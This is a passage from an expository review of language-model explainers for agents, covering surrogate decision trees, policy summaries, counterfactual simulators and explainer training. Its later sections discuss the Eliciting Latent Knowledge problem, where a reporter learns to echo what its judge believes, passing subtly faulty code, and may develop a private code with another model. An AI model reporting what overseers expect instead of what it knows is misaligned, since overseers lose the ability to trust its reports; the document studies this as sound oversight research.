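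A small gap isn't enough by itself, since an overseer that guessed at random between the two strategies would have no gap and be right half the time. The calculation also assumes both agents are equally easy to read. The long-term figures for the tree path suggest they aren't, because GPT-4 did worse on the agent it expected. Zhang and colleagues think this is because the rescuing agent's paths mix tests for rubble with tests for unexplored rooms. The ambiguous states are the cleanest comparison.

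The same pattern appeared when GPT-4 used its own explanations to predict the agent's next move from an ambiguous state. For the rescuing agent, its predictions were right 80% to 85% of the time, whichever input it was given. For the exploring agent, they were right 90% of the time with the tree path, 30% with the description and 5% with recorded behaviour.

The agents that followed a fixed route were even harder for an overseer with strong expectations to explain, because they had no sensible goal. GPT-4 recognised this in 80% of explanations with the tree path, 5% with recordings and none with the description alone. Yet it predicted the next move correctly 65% of the time with recordings, compared with 40% with the tree path. With recordings, it had noticed that the agent kept going north and south, but not that it was ignoring the victims. An overseer can predict an agent quite well and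 still give the wrong reason for what it does.

### How far to trust the comparison

The tree path had some advantages besides its content. It was short enough to write in English. Describing one state fully in English takes about 1,200 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads), so Zhang and colleagues wrote the states in the other two inputs as rows of ones and zeros, which take about 440. They also warned GPT-4 in the tree path's prompt that the agent might not be acting optimally, but the published search-and-rescue prompts for the other inputs contain no such warning.

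One of the worked examples may have made the gap larger. The appendix labels it as the exploring agent, but the explanation describes the engineer as heading for the closest rubble. A human expert wrote the explanation without knowing which strategy the agent was following. If the label is right, GPT-4 was given an example containing the same mistake that was counted against it in the test. However, the tree-path prompt contains an example with the same label and much the same interpretation, and GPT-4 still recognised the exploring agent when it was given the path.

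The agents probably suited the method too, because they followed rules written by people, and rules such as "visit unexplored rooms before clearing rubble" translate easily into a tree. A trained neural network may not have such rules.

The language models are also old. The same accuracy figures appear in *Understanding Your Agent* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023), so they describe GPT-4 as it was three years ago. A current model would probably get more out of the recordings, because seeing an engineer walk past rubble is enough to identify the exploring agent. It could gain less from the bare description, which contains hardly any information about the agent beyond an occasional clue, such as rubble left in an explored room. Better models should therefore narrow the gap more for recordings than for descriptions, and a builder can check this by running the same pair of agents again.

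In the 2023 paper, Zhang and colleagues also counted explanations that contained invented facts or faulty reasoning. For the fixed-route agents, these made up 5% of GPT-4's explanations with the tree path, 30% with the description and 57% with recordings. The researchers suggest that GPT-4 made cautious statements when it had little information and bolder ones when it had data it couldn't interpret. Adding raw logs to a prompt may therefore make the explanations worse.

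Even with the tree path, GPT-4 had to infer some things. In ambiguous states, it identified the exploring agent's strategy 90% of the time but the room the agent was heading for only 35% of the time. The path lists the facts that bear on the current move, and these often don't determine where the agent will end up.

### What people made of the explanations

Zhang and colleagues then showed explanations to 29 people, mostly university students. The participants watched an animation of the agents, predicted the next move, read an explanation and predicted again. They were significantly more accurate with explanations from the tree path than with explanations from recorded behaviour, a plain printout of the path or no explanation. The odds of a correct answer were 4 to 18 times higher, but the main text and the appendix give these figures for different comparisons, so the size of each advantage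 is unclear. Explanations by a human expert did not do significantly better than the tree-path ones, but the two led to different results in only 16 cases, too few to show that they are equally good.

When participants compared explanations in pairs and chose the more helpful one, they had no significant preference for the tree path over recorded behaviour. In interviews, some said they had noticed that an explanation didn't match the agent's strategy but liked it as much or more anyway, because it could have been true of some other agent. So people did not reliably prefer the explanations that helped them predict the agent. A company that chose its explainer based on user preference could easily pick one that is worse at helping users predict the agent.

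The 2023 study, with 40 participants and 1,106 answers, had found a preference for the tree path, so the two studies have conflicting results on what people prefer. In both, invented content made little consistent difference to people's preferences.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that people can't reliably detect invented content. Participants marked anything that looked false or illogical, and their marks had no significant relation to where the real errors were. But the estimate is very imprecise: its standard error implies a 95% interval for the odds ratio of about 0.26 to 10, so the data would also fit people who were fairly good at spotting errors. A safer conclusion is that nobody should rely on listeners to catch these errors until a larger study shows that they can.

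Listeners may also fail to notice projection in particular, because those who share the overseer's expectations have no reason to question an explanation that confirms them. In a small study from the 2023 paper, ten people read explanations and could then question the language model about them. Like GPT-4, they tended to assume that the agent would rescue first. They found the follow-up questions helpful when the agent was exploring but not when it was rescuing.

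### Summarising a whole policy

A decision path explains one move, but a buyer or an auditor will more often want to know how the agent behaves in general. *From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) describes SySLLM, a system that summarises that behaviour from recordings, without a surrogate.

SySLLM first turns every observation and action into a sentence, using rules hand-written for each environment. A language model, gpt-4-turbo, then reads the sentences from many episodes with a description of the task, and summarises the agent's goals and habits. If the sentences don't fit in the prompt, the model summarises them in batches and then summarises the summaries. Because the model's summaries vary between runs, SySLLM generates several and converts each to a vector that represents its meaning. It then chooses one at a moderate distance from the average vector, because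 summaries close to the average tend to be too general and those far away too specific.

Admoni and colleagues tried this on nine agents. Seven played small grid puzzles with keys, doors and lava, and two played Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft. For eight of the agents, graduate students experienced in training such systems watched a two-minute video and wrote their own summaries. On average, SySLLM's summaries covered 84% of these experts' points, and the experts agreed with 84% of the points in SySLLM's summaries, with partial matches counting as half.

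These are good scores, but they measure agreement with what an expert sees in a video. The experts never had access to the agents' reasons, and they may well share the language model's expectations about how a player thinks. One of the Crafter agents picked its actions at random. SySLLM's summary of it describes repeated failed attempts at crafting as "reflecting a lack of strategic adaptation and learning from past failures". The experts gave this summary a precision of 0.929, the highest of all. Most of its points accurately describe what happened on screen. But the summary treats the agent as a bad player, when the main fact about it is that it wasn't trying to do anything.

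All the experts rejected a statement that one grid agent "frequently checks for walls in its path and adjacent tiles". A viewer could not have seen the agent checking.

The researchers also showed 192 people a SySLLM summary and a set of video highlights, and 75.5% preferred the text. When participants had to match a summary or a set of highlights to the right agent, their success rates did not differ significantly between the two formats. With the short-sighted agent, which could see only the nine squares around it, readers of the text were significantly more confident but not significantly more accurate.

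Some of their comments appear in an earlier version of the paper, *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025). One participant liked the text because "it describes information that isn't visible in the video". Another believed the text revealed the agent's code, including a strategy of always turning right at a wall. But the agent was a trained neural network, and SySLLM had no access to its internals. The language model had found a pattern in the captions, and the participant took it for a rule the agent was following.

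Unlike a decision tree, SySLLM doesn't require anyone to train or check a copy of the agent, and it can describe habits that no single decision path would show. But it leaves much more to the overseer, and its evaluation has no equivalent of the rescuing and exploring agents, so it doesn't show how much of a summary came from the overseer's expectations. Admoni (2026) acknowledges in *Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents* that the faithfulness of such summaries becomes harder to assess as they become more abstract and fluent.

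### Where the tree miscopies the agent

An explanation based on a surrogate describes the surrogate rather than the agent itself. Zhang and colleagues' surrogate trees chose the same action as the agent 83% to 100% of the time in the search-and-rescue game, 78% in Pac-Man, and 75% in a game about finding a red ball in a small room. When the tree and the agent disagree, the system gives no explanation. This rule is sensible, but it leaves a quarter of the agent's moves in the last game unexplained, and those are probably the less routine ones.

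A larger tree and better inputs can reduce the disagreement. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, used decision trees to copy the policies of simulated drones that search for targets together. Trees given the drones' raw observations agreed with the policies 78.2% of the time. Agreement rose to 97.9% after the researchers added features they had designed, such as the distance to the nearest target. Those features reflect what the researchers think matters to a drone, so even a very accurate tree describes the agent's behaviour partly in the researchers' terms rather than the agent's own.

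The more accurate trees were also much larger. A tree limited to ten tests in a row agreed with the policy 91.2% of the time. Allowing 15 tests raised agreement to 97.9% but required about 1,800 branching points, and allowing 20 raised it to 98.3% with about 4,200. A person could read one path through a tree of that size, but not the whole tree.

The remaining 2.1% matters more than it seems to. Over an episode of 200 steps it comes to about four wrong moves per drone, and one wrong move can change everything after it. Farooq and Iqbal give a worst-case limit for this. If a tree has probability p of something bad happening, disagrees with the policy on a fraction ε of states and runs for H steps, the policy's own probability is at most

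p + Hε

For their drones, the chance of collision in the tree is 0.3%, so the limit is 0.003 + 200 × 0.021, or about 4.2. Since no probability can exceed 1, this guarantees nothing. They also ran the original policies and found that collisions were about as rare as the trees had predicted. The errors were concentrated elsewhere, and 68% of them occurred where a drone had at least three others within communication range. An overseer that relied on these trees would be least reliable about how the drones behave in a crowd, which may be what people most want explained.

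*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) judges a surrogate mainly by how well it performs the task and treats its agreement with the agent as secondary. In a game about landing a spacecraft, one surrogate, a tree, agreed with the agent in 78% of states but earned only 45.6% of the agent's score. Another, a formula that gives each action a probability, agreed in 73% of states and earned 198.4%. The formula is clearly the better readable replacement for the agent, but its score makes it suspicious as an explanation, because a copy that scores twice as much must be doing something the agent doesn't do.

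Even when a copy scores as well as the original, it may behave differently. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026), a tree copied a controller that keeps a pole balanced on a moving cart. The tree succeeded in all 50 test episodes. But the original applied smoothly varying forces, while the tree switched rapidly between a few fixed ones. An explanation of why the cart was shaking would therefore apply only to the tree.

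### When the agent sees images

Zhang and colleagues' method uses a decision tree, which tests inputs one at a time. Each input therefore has to mean something by itself, such as whether a room contains rubble. A single pixel means very little, so the method doesn't work for agents that take images as input.

Qian and colleagues use a neural network to compress each game screen into 16 numbers, then build a decision tree on those numbers. In their Ms. Pac-Man example, the tree selects action 7 because feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97 and feature 11 is at most 20.08. These steps are easy to follow, but they don't explain the choice because nobody knows what the features represent.

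Qian and colleagues then use Gemini 2.5 Pro to put the trees into ordinary language. If a language model is told that the game is Ms. Pac-Man and that the agent turned away when feature 13 was high, it could easily interpret feature 13 as a ghost. This would reintroduce the projection that the trees were built to prevent.

### Why a path is only a correlate of the agent's reasons

Even if the tree copies the agent perfectly and all its inputs have clear names, it could still give the wrong reasons for the agent's actions. Training rewards the tree for choosing the same actions as the agent, so it can use any feature that predicts those actions.

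The Pong agent that follows its opponent's paddle is the obvious problem case. The opponent's paddle stays so close to the ball's height that a tree testing the ball's height would copy the agent almost perfectly. An overseer shown the tree's path would faithfully report that the agent moved up because the ball was high. The error would come from the surrogate tree, and the overseer's expectations would give it no reason to object.

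Zhang and colleagues accept that their explanations may not match the agent's actual decision process. They compare the explanations to people's theories about other people, pets and robots, which can be useful even when wrong in detail. This defence is reasonable when the listener wants to predict ordinary behaviour, but not when the Pong agent is about to face a different opponent.

Comparing the tree's actions with the agent's in more ordinary games would not expose the error. A more direct test is to remove the features identified as critical in an explanation and see whether the agent's performance falls. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this test as common. If hiding the ball made little difference to the Pong agent's performance, the tree would be wrong about how much the agent relies on the ball.

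A builder can also keep several surrogates instead of choosing one. The system in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) writes many short Python programs that could have produced the behaviour so far, and weights each one by how well it fits. In one example, a robot that picks up a toy might be tidying toys away in the bedroom or putting them on chairs in the living room, and the system keeps both explanations until the robot puts the toy on a chair. For Pong, the system could hold one program that follows the ball and one that follows the opponent. After a hundred ordinary games the two would still have nearly equal weights, which would show an overseer that the evidence did not yet distinguish between the two explanations.

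## Letting the overseer check its account against the agent

An overseer that can run a Pong agent can test two explanations of its behavior instead of choosing between them from recordings. For each explanation, it can predict what the agent would do in a changed situation if that explanation were right, then make the change and check. If the opponent's paddle freezes, an agent that follows the ball should play much as before, while one that follows that paddle should freeze too.

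A single trial like this can outweigh a strong expectation. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the overseer is 95% sure the agent follows the ball, which is odds of 19 to 1. With the opponent frozen, a paddle-follower would stay still in 90% of trials and a ball-follower in 2%. Staying still is therefore 45 times as likely for a paddle-follower, so if the agent doesn't move, the odds become 19 to 45 and the overseer's confidence that it follows the ball drops to about 30%. A second trial with the same result would lower it to below 1%.

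### Questioning a driving simulator

*Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes AXIS, a system that runs such trials on simulated self-driving cars. The language model receives a user's question and a log of what the cars did, and it can give the simulator four commands. "Remove" takes a car out of the scene, and "add" puts in a new one with a starting point and a goal. "Whatif" makes a car carry out a named manoeuvre from a given moment. "What" only looks up what a car was doing. After each command, the simulator returns the new trajectories and rewards, and the language model writes a provisional explanation. It can stop when it has enough information, and must give a final answer after at most ten rounds.

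In one example, car 1 cuts in front of car 0 from the left and brakes for a right turn. Car 0 moves into the left lane, and the user asks why. The language model looks up car 1 and learns that it was changing lanes. When the model removes car 1, car 0 stays in its lane. When it puts car 1 back and forces car 0 to stay in its lane, the result is less safe and less efficient. The model also looks up car 2, sees that it was giving way, and concludes that car 2 had no influence, although the model would have had to remove car 2 to test that. It answers that car 1 had blocked car 0's path and was slowing it down.

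Without the simulator, GPT-4.1 said car 0 took the chance to improve its position because car 1 had moved ahead and created space. Drivers do change lanes for that reason, but in this case car 1 had taken space away.

Gyevnár and colleagues tested five language models on 22 questions about ten scenarios. Another language model, Claude 3.5, scored each explanation from 1 to 5 against the researchers' description of the scenario. It also used the explanation to predict the car's goal and next manoeuvre, choosing from four options each time.

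| Model | Correctness, alone | Correctness, AXIS | Goal, alone | Goal, AXIS | Next manoeuvre, alone | Next manoeuvre, AXIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 | 3.23 | 59% | 73% | 59% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 | 3.18 | 50% | 73% | 59% | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 | 3.59 | 45% | 64% | 27% | 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59 | 4.23 | 55% | 68% | 59% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 | 4.00 | 50% | 50% | 59% | 50% |

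With no explanation, the judge correctly predicted the goal 56% of the time and the next manoeuvre 53% of the time, so the explanations the models wrote on their own did not help on average. Explanations from AXIS helped the judge predict the goal for four of the five models, but the next manoeuvre for only two.

These gains are less certain than they look. An improvement from 59% to 73% is three more questions out of 22, and the correctness scores have standard errors of 0.22 to 0.34 points. AXIS also wrote an explanation after every round, and the published scores are for the best-rated round, while a model on its own had a single attempt. An earlier version of the paper, *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (2025), prints the judge's reference answers in an appendix, and one wrongly has a car changing lanes to the left in a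 scenario where it moved right.

In one scenario, a car stops at a junction as if to give way, then drives on and causes a collision. The language models mostly ignored this and explained only what the other car did. Gyevnár and colleagues suggest that the models assumed every driver was rational, since they never used the simulator to test what happens when a car acts irrationally. An overseer that can run checks may therefore still keep a wrong assumption, because the assumption also influences which checks it runs.

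The check also depends on whose behaviour the simulator reproduces. AXIS assumes that the simulator approximates both the road and the policies of all the cars. If the simulated car 0 runs on a stand-in for the real controller, removing car 1 shows what the stand-in would do, and the overseer is again explaining a surrogate rather than the agent. If the builder can copy the agent's learned policy, the simulator should run that copy.

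### Matching questions to tools

In AXIS the language model chooses which trial to run, whereas in TalkToAgent, which Kim and colleagues built for experts in the agent's field, the user's question mostly determines the trial. A language model called the coordinator reads the question and picks one of five tools. One measures how much each input contributed to an action, and another breaks down the agent's expected reward by objective and over time. The other three run alternatives by holding an action at a chosen value for a while, making the agent's actions more cautious or bolder, or replacing the agent with a different controller. Another language model then explains the resulting graphs.

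Kim and colleagues tested this on an agent that controls two pumps and has to keep the water in two of four connected tanks at set levels. If a user asks what a more cautious agent would have done, the system computes

new voltage = last new voltage + α × (agent's voltage − last new voltage)

An α of 0.3 moves the pump only 30% of the way towards the agent's setting at each step, and an α above 1 overshoots it. If the user asks about a different controller, one language model writes the code and another checks that it does what the user wanted. If the code fails, a third suggests corrections, for up to ten attempts.

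On 90 sample questions, GPT-4.1 chose the right tool 97.5% of the time when its prompt included a few examples. The smallest model tested scored 88.7%. Most errors came from requests that more than one tool could have handled, such as "keep the same action".

This accuracy shows that the coordinator understood the questions, but not that the explanations were faithful. Kim and colleagues assessed faithfulness only by discussing examples. Still, the system gives the overseer facts that it would have had trouble guessing. In one case, the voltage of pump 1 depended mostly on the error in tank 2, and the voltage of pump 2 on the error in tank 1. The weak point is the last step, in which the language model is prompted to relate the graphs to a general description of the tanks. A model that knows a lot about process control could easily add a reason that no tool had found.

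### Training an explainer on what its readers can predict

A builder can train the overseer to write better explanations instead of checking them one at a time. The result depends on how the training scores an explanation. In *Translate Policy to Language*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) reward explanations that let a reader work out what the agent did.

The explainer is given the situation and the events leading up to it, but not the agent's action, so it can't earn a reward by restating that action. A separate reader model then gets the situation and the explanation, and assigns a probability to each possible action. The more strongly the explanation points the reader to the agent's real action, the higher the reward. Each sentence also earns credit for how much it changes the reader's probability. For example, a sentence about low health that raises the probability of "retreat" from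 0.3 to 0.5 earns 0.2.

The readers are three small language models that make mistakes, so Yang and colleagues train another network on their probabilities, using only cases in which a reader picked the right action. Given the situation and the explanation, this network turns random numbers into a score for each action. Different random numbers give different scores, much as different people would, and the average becomes the reward. In a law question about a customer who slips on an egg roll, a reader gave the wrong answer a probability of 93%, even though the explanation included the decisive fact that the egg roll had been on the floor for a long time. The trained network gave the right answer the highest score.

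Yang and colleagues also prove that this network can remove most of the readers' errors if the errors behave like random noise centred on zero and the network's starting noise is about the same size. The theorem does not cover errors that come from an expectation all the readers share, such as the assumption that Pong players watch the ball.

In the main test, GPT-4o read the explanations and tried to name the agent's decision. For battles in the strategy game StarCraft II, it was right 76.4% of the time. Its accuracy was 64.0% when the explainer had trained directly on the readers' probabilities, and 72.2% with the best competing method. Hiding any explicit mention of the action lowered the 76.4% to 74.3%. Yang and colleagues also recruited 45 people to predict the answers to maths problems. The participants were right 89.2% of the time with these explanations, and 63.5% and 59.1% of the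 time with those from two competing methods.

These are large improvements, but in the exam questions that Yang and colleagues print, the decision the reader has to recover is the correct answer, so an explainer can do well just by answering the questions correctly. The same problem arises with any competent agent. In Pong, the explanation "the ball is high, so the paddle should go up" leads the reader to the right action and earns the full reward, even if the agent is following the other paddle and not the ball.

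The reward penalises projection when it leads to a wrong prediction. In Zhang and colleagues' search-and-rescue game, an explainer that thought the exploring engineer wanted to clear rubble would lose reward every time the engineer walked past some.

### Prompting, search and fine-tuning

*Evaluating the effectiveness of LLMs for explainable deep reinforcement learning* (Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways to get explanations from a language model. The simplest, chain-of-thought prompting, has the model reason through the agent's choice. The second is a tree search in which a model criticises its explanation, rewrites it, scores the new version and continues from the most promising one. The third is fine-tuning on 500 examples per task that a stronger model wrote and people checked.

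The agents balanced a pole on a cart or landed a spacecraft. Each prompt contained the state, the action and how much each input had influenced the action. Experts scored each explanation from 0 to 2 for soundness (whether the reasoning is correct and fits the agent's goal) and for fidelity (whether the explanation uses the most influential inputs).

On the landing task, GPT-4o's average soundness was 1.05 with prompting, 1.84 with search and 1.75 with fine-tuning. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, scored 0.48 with prompting, 1.00 with search and 1.90 with fine-tuning. The two reasoning models in the test, o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1, scored at least 1.93 with prompting alone. Since current models are much stronger than either, the choice of method probably matters mainly to builders who have to use a small model.

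How the search scored different versions of an explanation mattered more than how it criticized them. When Llama 3.1 70B wrote the explanations, switching only the scorer to DeepSeek-R1 raised soundness from 1.22 to 1.90, while switching only the critic raised it to 1.27. The search selects explanations that score highly, so their quality depends on the scorer.

That makes the scoring rules important, but they have a serious flaw for anyone worried about projection. An explanation that contradicts the agent's objective gets zero for soundness and therefore zero for fidelity. Belouadah and colleagues give "The agent pushes left to move away from the pad" as an example of an unsound explanation. But a badly trained lander might do exactly that, and the true explanation would then score zero on both measures. A builder who trained an explainer on these scores would teach it that agents always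 pursue their official goals.

### Translators and simulators

Every method that trains an explainer on somebody's verdicts has a version of this problem. The Alignment Research Center, an AI safety group, described it in general terms in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). In the report's example, an AI system guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. People train an extra part, the reporter, to answer questions about what is going on, such as whether the diamond is still there. They can only train it on cases where they are confident of the answer.

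The reporter may learn to be a direct translator, which puts what the system has worked out into human terms, or a human simulator, which answers with what a person watching the video would believe. If a thief takes the diamond and sets up a screen that shows it still in place, the translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the simulator answers that it is there.

An overseer's position is slightly different, because it reports on another system and may not know the answer itself. But the same split appears once the overseer has evidence that its judge lacks. For example, an overseer might have studied each Pong agent against many opponents, while its judge watches one clip and marks the explanation right or wrong.

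| Clip | What the agent follows | What the judge believes | Translator's answer | Simulator's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary game | Ball | Ball | Ball (right) | Ball (right) |
| Opponent frozen, agent stays still | Paddle | Paddle | Paddle (right) | Paddle (right) |
| Ordinary game | Paddle | Ball | Paddle (marked wrong) | Ball (marked right) |

If training uses 90 clips like those in the top two rows, the translator and the simulator both score 90 out of 90, so the scores don't distinguish them. If ten clips like the one in the bottom row are added, the simulator scores 100 out of 100 and the translator only 90, so the training favours the overseer that repeats the judge's mistake.

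Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, made this precise. For a question about some fact Y,

- the honest answer is the y that maximises P(Y = y | what the system observes), using the system's own beliefs
- the simulator's answer is the y that maximises P(Y = y | what the judge observes)

They prove that if the judge makes mistakes in training that the system can learn to predict, every system that does as well as possible under that training is a simulator. If the judge is always right in training but would be wrong elsewhere, the training may still produce a simulator. In their example, a model learns to spot faulty code from an engineer's labels. Even if all the labels are correct, the model may learn to predict the engineer's opinion, and it will then pass code whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to notice.

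The result about a perfect judge shows that even such a judge can't guarantee that training will avoid producing a simulator. It doesn't give the chance of getting one, and it applies only to training that doesn't favor any system over others that perform equally well. The result about a fallible judge is more worrying for explainers in practice. In Belouadah and colleagues' study, a panel of language-model judges matched the experts' scores exactly for 76% of explanations on soundness and 72% on fidelity. Some of the panel's errors probably follow patterns that an explainer could learn.

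### Remedies and their weaknesses

The obvious remedy is a better-informed judge. Christiano and colleagues consider having one person secretly operate the vault, try to fool the others, and then label what happened. An overseer could similarly be trained on agents whose rules the experimenters wrote, like those in Zhang and colleagues' tests. This would catch an overseer that imitates a casual viewer. But the overseer could still learn to imitate the best-informed person available, and would then fail on anything that no person understands.

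Other remedies try to make training favor the translator when it and the simulator score equally well. A penalty on size might do this, because a simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think. But if the system's own model is large and strange enough, a translator could have to be larger than a simulator. A penalty on computing time has a similar weakness, although Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about it because a translator can reuse work the system has already done.

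Trainers could also look for inconsistent reports. If two thefts are nearly identical, but the tampering is visible in one and hidden in the other, a simulator will report only the visible tampering, and the mismatch might expose it. But a more sophisticated simulator could keep its reports consistent.

The Alignment Research Center later offered prizes for further ideas and received 197 proposals. According to its *ELK prize results*, the most common prize-winning idea was to reward a reporter whose answers help another AI system with some task. This is close to what Yang and colleagues do with their readers. The objection is that the reporter and the other system could develop a private code, in which the wording of an answer carries information that its meaning doesn't. Yang and colleagues train their explainer and reward network in alternation, so a code is possible in principle. But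 their human readers had no chance to learn a code and were still highly accurate, which is good evidence that none developed on the maths problems.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model under judges of varying quality and telling it how good a judge to expect. After training, users ask for the answer that an ideal judge would approve. This method rewards the model for learning how answers change as judges improve. But no judge in training is ideal, so the model has to extrapolate, and it could learn to imitate a judge only slightly better than the best one it trained under.

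Christiano and colleagues reject a remedy if they can describe one plausible case in which it fails. That standard suits people who want a guarantee for very powerful systems, but someone building an explainer for a warehouse robot can reasonably use several imperfect remedies together.

Such a builder can also test the explanation against the agent's behaviour, which the vault's owners cannot do. The overseer explains the Pong agent and uses its explanation to predict what will happen when the opponent freezes. Then somebody freezes the opponent. An overseer that gave the answer its judge expected will predict that the agent's paddle keeps moving, and that prediction will be scored as wrong, however convincing the judge found the explanation.

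Old assumptions can still influence which trials anyone runs. An overseer could learn to predict every trial its trainers think of and keep its old assumptions about everything else, so who chooses the test cases matters a great deal.

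## Putting the agent's concepts into words

An overseer can run the right trial, get a clear result and still explain it badly, because an explanation needs words for whatever the agent responds to. Sometimes the agent's symbols have ordinary names, such as a robot's entry for a green mug, and sometimes they have names that the overseer misreads. An agent may also rely on a distinction that nobody has a word for, in which case the overseer may use the nearest available word.

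### Looking up the answer in a robot's models

*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, by Britt Besch and colleagues, describes a robot whose symbols have names. The robot is a wheelchair-mounted arm that helps people with severe motor impairments handle everyday objects. The user steers the arm with a joystick, and the robot offers to complete actions such as grasping a mug. If it doesn't offer the action the user expects, the user can ask why.

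A language model answers by searching the robot's object database, its model of the current scene (the world model), and its lists of available and blocked actions. The list of blocked actions includes the missing precondition for each one. Besch and colleagues distinguish five kinds of misunderstanding between the user and the robot, and the language model checks for them in a fixed order.

| Step | Question | What the user learns | Example |
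|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is the object in the object database? | If not, the robot doesn't know this kind of object | Grasping a toy pineapple |
| 2 | Is the action available now? | If so, there is no disagreement, because the robot can already do it | Grasping an apple in front of it |
| 3 | Is the object in the world model? | If not, the robot hasn't detected one here | Grasping a purple mug |
| 4 | Is the action on the blocked list? | If so, a precondition is missing | Pouring before grasping the thermos |
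| 4 | The same question | If not, the robot has never learned the action | Cutting an apple |

The language model matches the user's words to the robot's ("greenish cup" to "green_mug") and puts the result into a sentence. The reason given in that sentence comes from the robot's records, so the language model has little room to project its own ideas onto the robot.

The robot's records can be wrong. The robot may explain that it can't open a drawer because the drawer is already open, when the user can see that it is closed. The explanation is wrong about the drawer, but the user needs it because it accurately shows what the robot has recorded. The user can reply that the drawer is closed, and the language model corrects the record.

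Besch and colleagues tested the system on 40 episodes, each with a camera image, a world model and a user's question. They ran each episode three times with Mistral Small 3.2, a fairly small open model. The right answer was a missing object in 13 episodes and an unmet precondition in 11. In the other 16, the system had to suggest how to recover, for example by moving the wheelchair to get a better view. One of the researchers and the language model itself each marked the answers, and their marks averaged 100% accuracy for missing objects, 78.8% for preconditions and 78.1% for recovery.

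The same language model did considerably worse on all three when it had the image and a general description of the robot but none of the robot's records, because its general knowledge of kitchens did not include what the robot believed about this one. It did worse on the explanations even though its prompt stated that the robot had either failed to detect an object or misjudged the state of the scene.

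The search order has one weakness. When the system can't find an action on either list, it concludes that the robot never learned it. If the user asks about "tipping out" the thermos and the language model fails to match this to the robot's "pour_from", the system will tell the user that the robot can't pour. The language model can also make false matches. In an early trial, it treated a greenish mug as present because there was a green apple in the scene.

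### Names that mislead

Most of the failures on preconditions seemed to come from unusual names. The robot's database listed a kitchen cabinet as "ikea_bagganas", after a product name, and the language model sometimes took it for an IKEA bag. When Besch and colleagues added a dictionary of unusual terms to the prompts, accuracy on preconditions rose from 78.8% to 92.4%.

That is a large gain for very little work, but the test was small. Eleven episodes run three times give 33 answers, so the improvement is only four or five more correct answers. The researchers also found the troublesome names by studying failures in these same episodes. A new kitchen would probably have its own odd names, which somebody would have to find.

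Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, dealt with misleading names differently. They connected a general language model to a chess network called Leela, and were concerned that the language model would carry over the non-chess meanings of words like "bishop" and "knight". So they gave it new tokens for the 12 types of piece and the 64 squares, and taught it what the tokens referred to by training it on questions about chess positions. This is more work than writing a dictionary, but the new tokens have no earlier meanings.

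A symbol with an ordinary name attracts less attention than one with an odd name, so it can mislead an overseer without anyone noticing if the robot uses it in an unusual sense. For example, a robot's software might set "door_closed" whenever a sensor reading falls below some threshold, which can also happen when the door is slightly ajar. An overseer would naturally read the symbol as "the door is shut". A good dictionary should therefore give both a plainer name for each symbol and the test that sets it.

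### Borrowing the user's concepts

A trained neural network may have no symbols to look up. In *Bridging the Gap*, Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues (2020) take the vocabulary from the user instead. Their example is a modified version of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player has to get past a skull to reach a key. The agent plans to jump over the skull, at a total cost of 20. The user asks why it doesn't just walk left or attack the skull.

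The user lists concepts that seem relevant, such as being on a ladder or having a skull immediately to the left. For each concept, the system trains a classifier on examples of game states with and without it. The classifiers can then label each concept as present or absent in any game state.

Walking left fails, so the system looks for a missing precondition. It starts with every concept that was absent when the action failed, including negative ones such as "no skull on the left". It then takes random walks from states near the plan and tries the action in the states it reaches. If walking left works in a state where a concept is absent, that concept can't be a precondition, so the system rules it out. "No skull on the left" is never ruled out, so the system gives it as the explanation.

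Attacking the skull works but has a high cost, so the system looks for the lowest cost it has observed for attacking while a skull is on the left. If that is 500, it can report that attacking then costs at least 500, which is enough to explain why the agent prefers a plan that costs 20.

Sometimes the system rules out every candidate, which means the user's list doesn't contain the right concept. The system then reports that the list is incomplete instead of choosing the least bad concept, and someone has to suggest more. An overseer could be good at suggesting them, since a language model can easily propose a hundred concepts for a game. Its expectations would do less harm here than usual, because the sampling would remove many of the concepts that don't fit.

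### How much confidence a concept deserves

A concept that survives may just have been lucky, so Sreedharan and colleagues calculate how likely it is to be a real precondition. Suppose the concept is present in a fraction p of all states. A real precondition is present every time the action works, while an irrelevant concept is present only with probability p. If the two possibilities start out equally likely and the concept has been present in all n states where the action worked, their formula gives

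confidence = 1 / (1 + pⁿ)

Take a rare concept, such as being on a ladder, and say that it is present in 20% of states. One successful action raises the confidence from 0.5 to 1/1.2, or 0.83, and three raise it to 0.99. "No skull on the left" is true nearly everywhere, say in 95% of states. One success then raises the confidence only to 0.51, ten raise it to 0.63, and it takes fifty to reach 0.93. (The percentages are invented, and the calculation assumes perfect classifiers and independent samples. The full method allows for classifiers that make mistakes.)

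In the tests, the method found the right concept every time, but once with a confidence of only 0.511 because the concept was so common. The system still chose it because it had eliminated all the others after about 100 samples. A builder who set a high confidence threshold would have withheld a correct explanation in that case.

High confidence can also mislead. Imagine that a light on the Fetch robot's arm goes out whenever the arm is tucked. "Light off" will then be true every time the robot drives, and if the light is usually on, confidence in that concept will soon be very high. The general version of the formula guards against this by letting p depend on the other concepts present in the state. The light is always off when the arm is tucked, so p is 1 and the confidence stays at 0.5, which is right when the evidence can't separate "light off" from "arm tucked". But Sreedharan and colleagues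 treated the concepts as independent in their experiments to simplify the calculation, and a builder who did the same would lose this protection.

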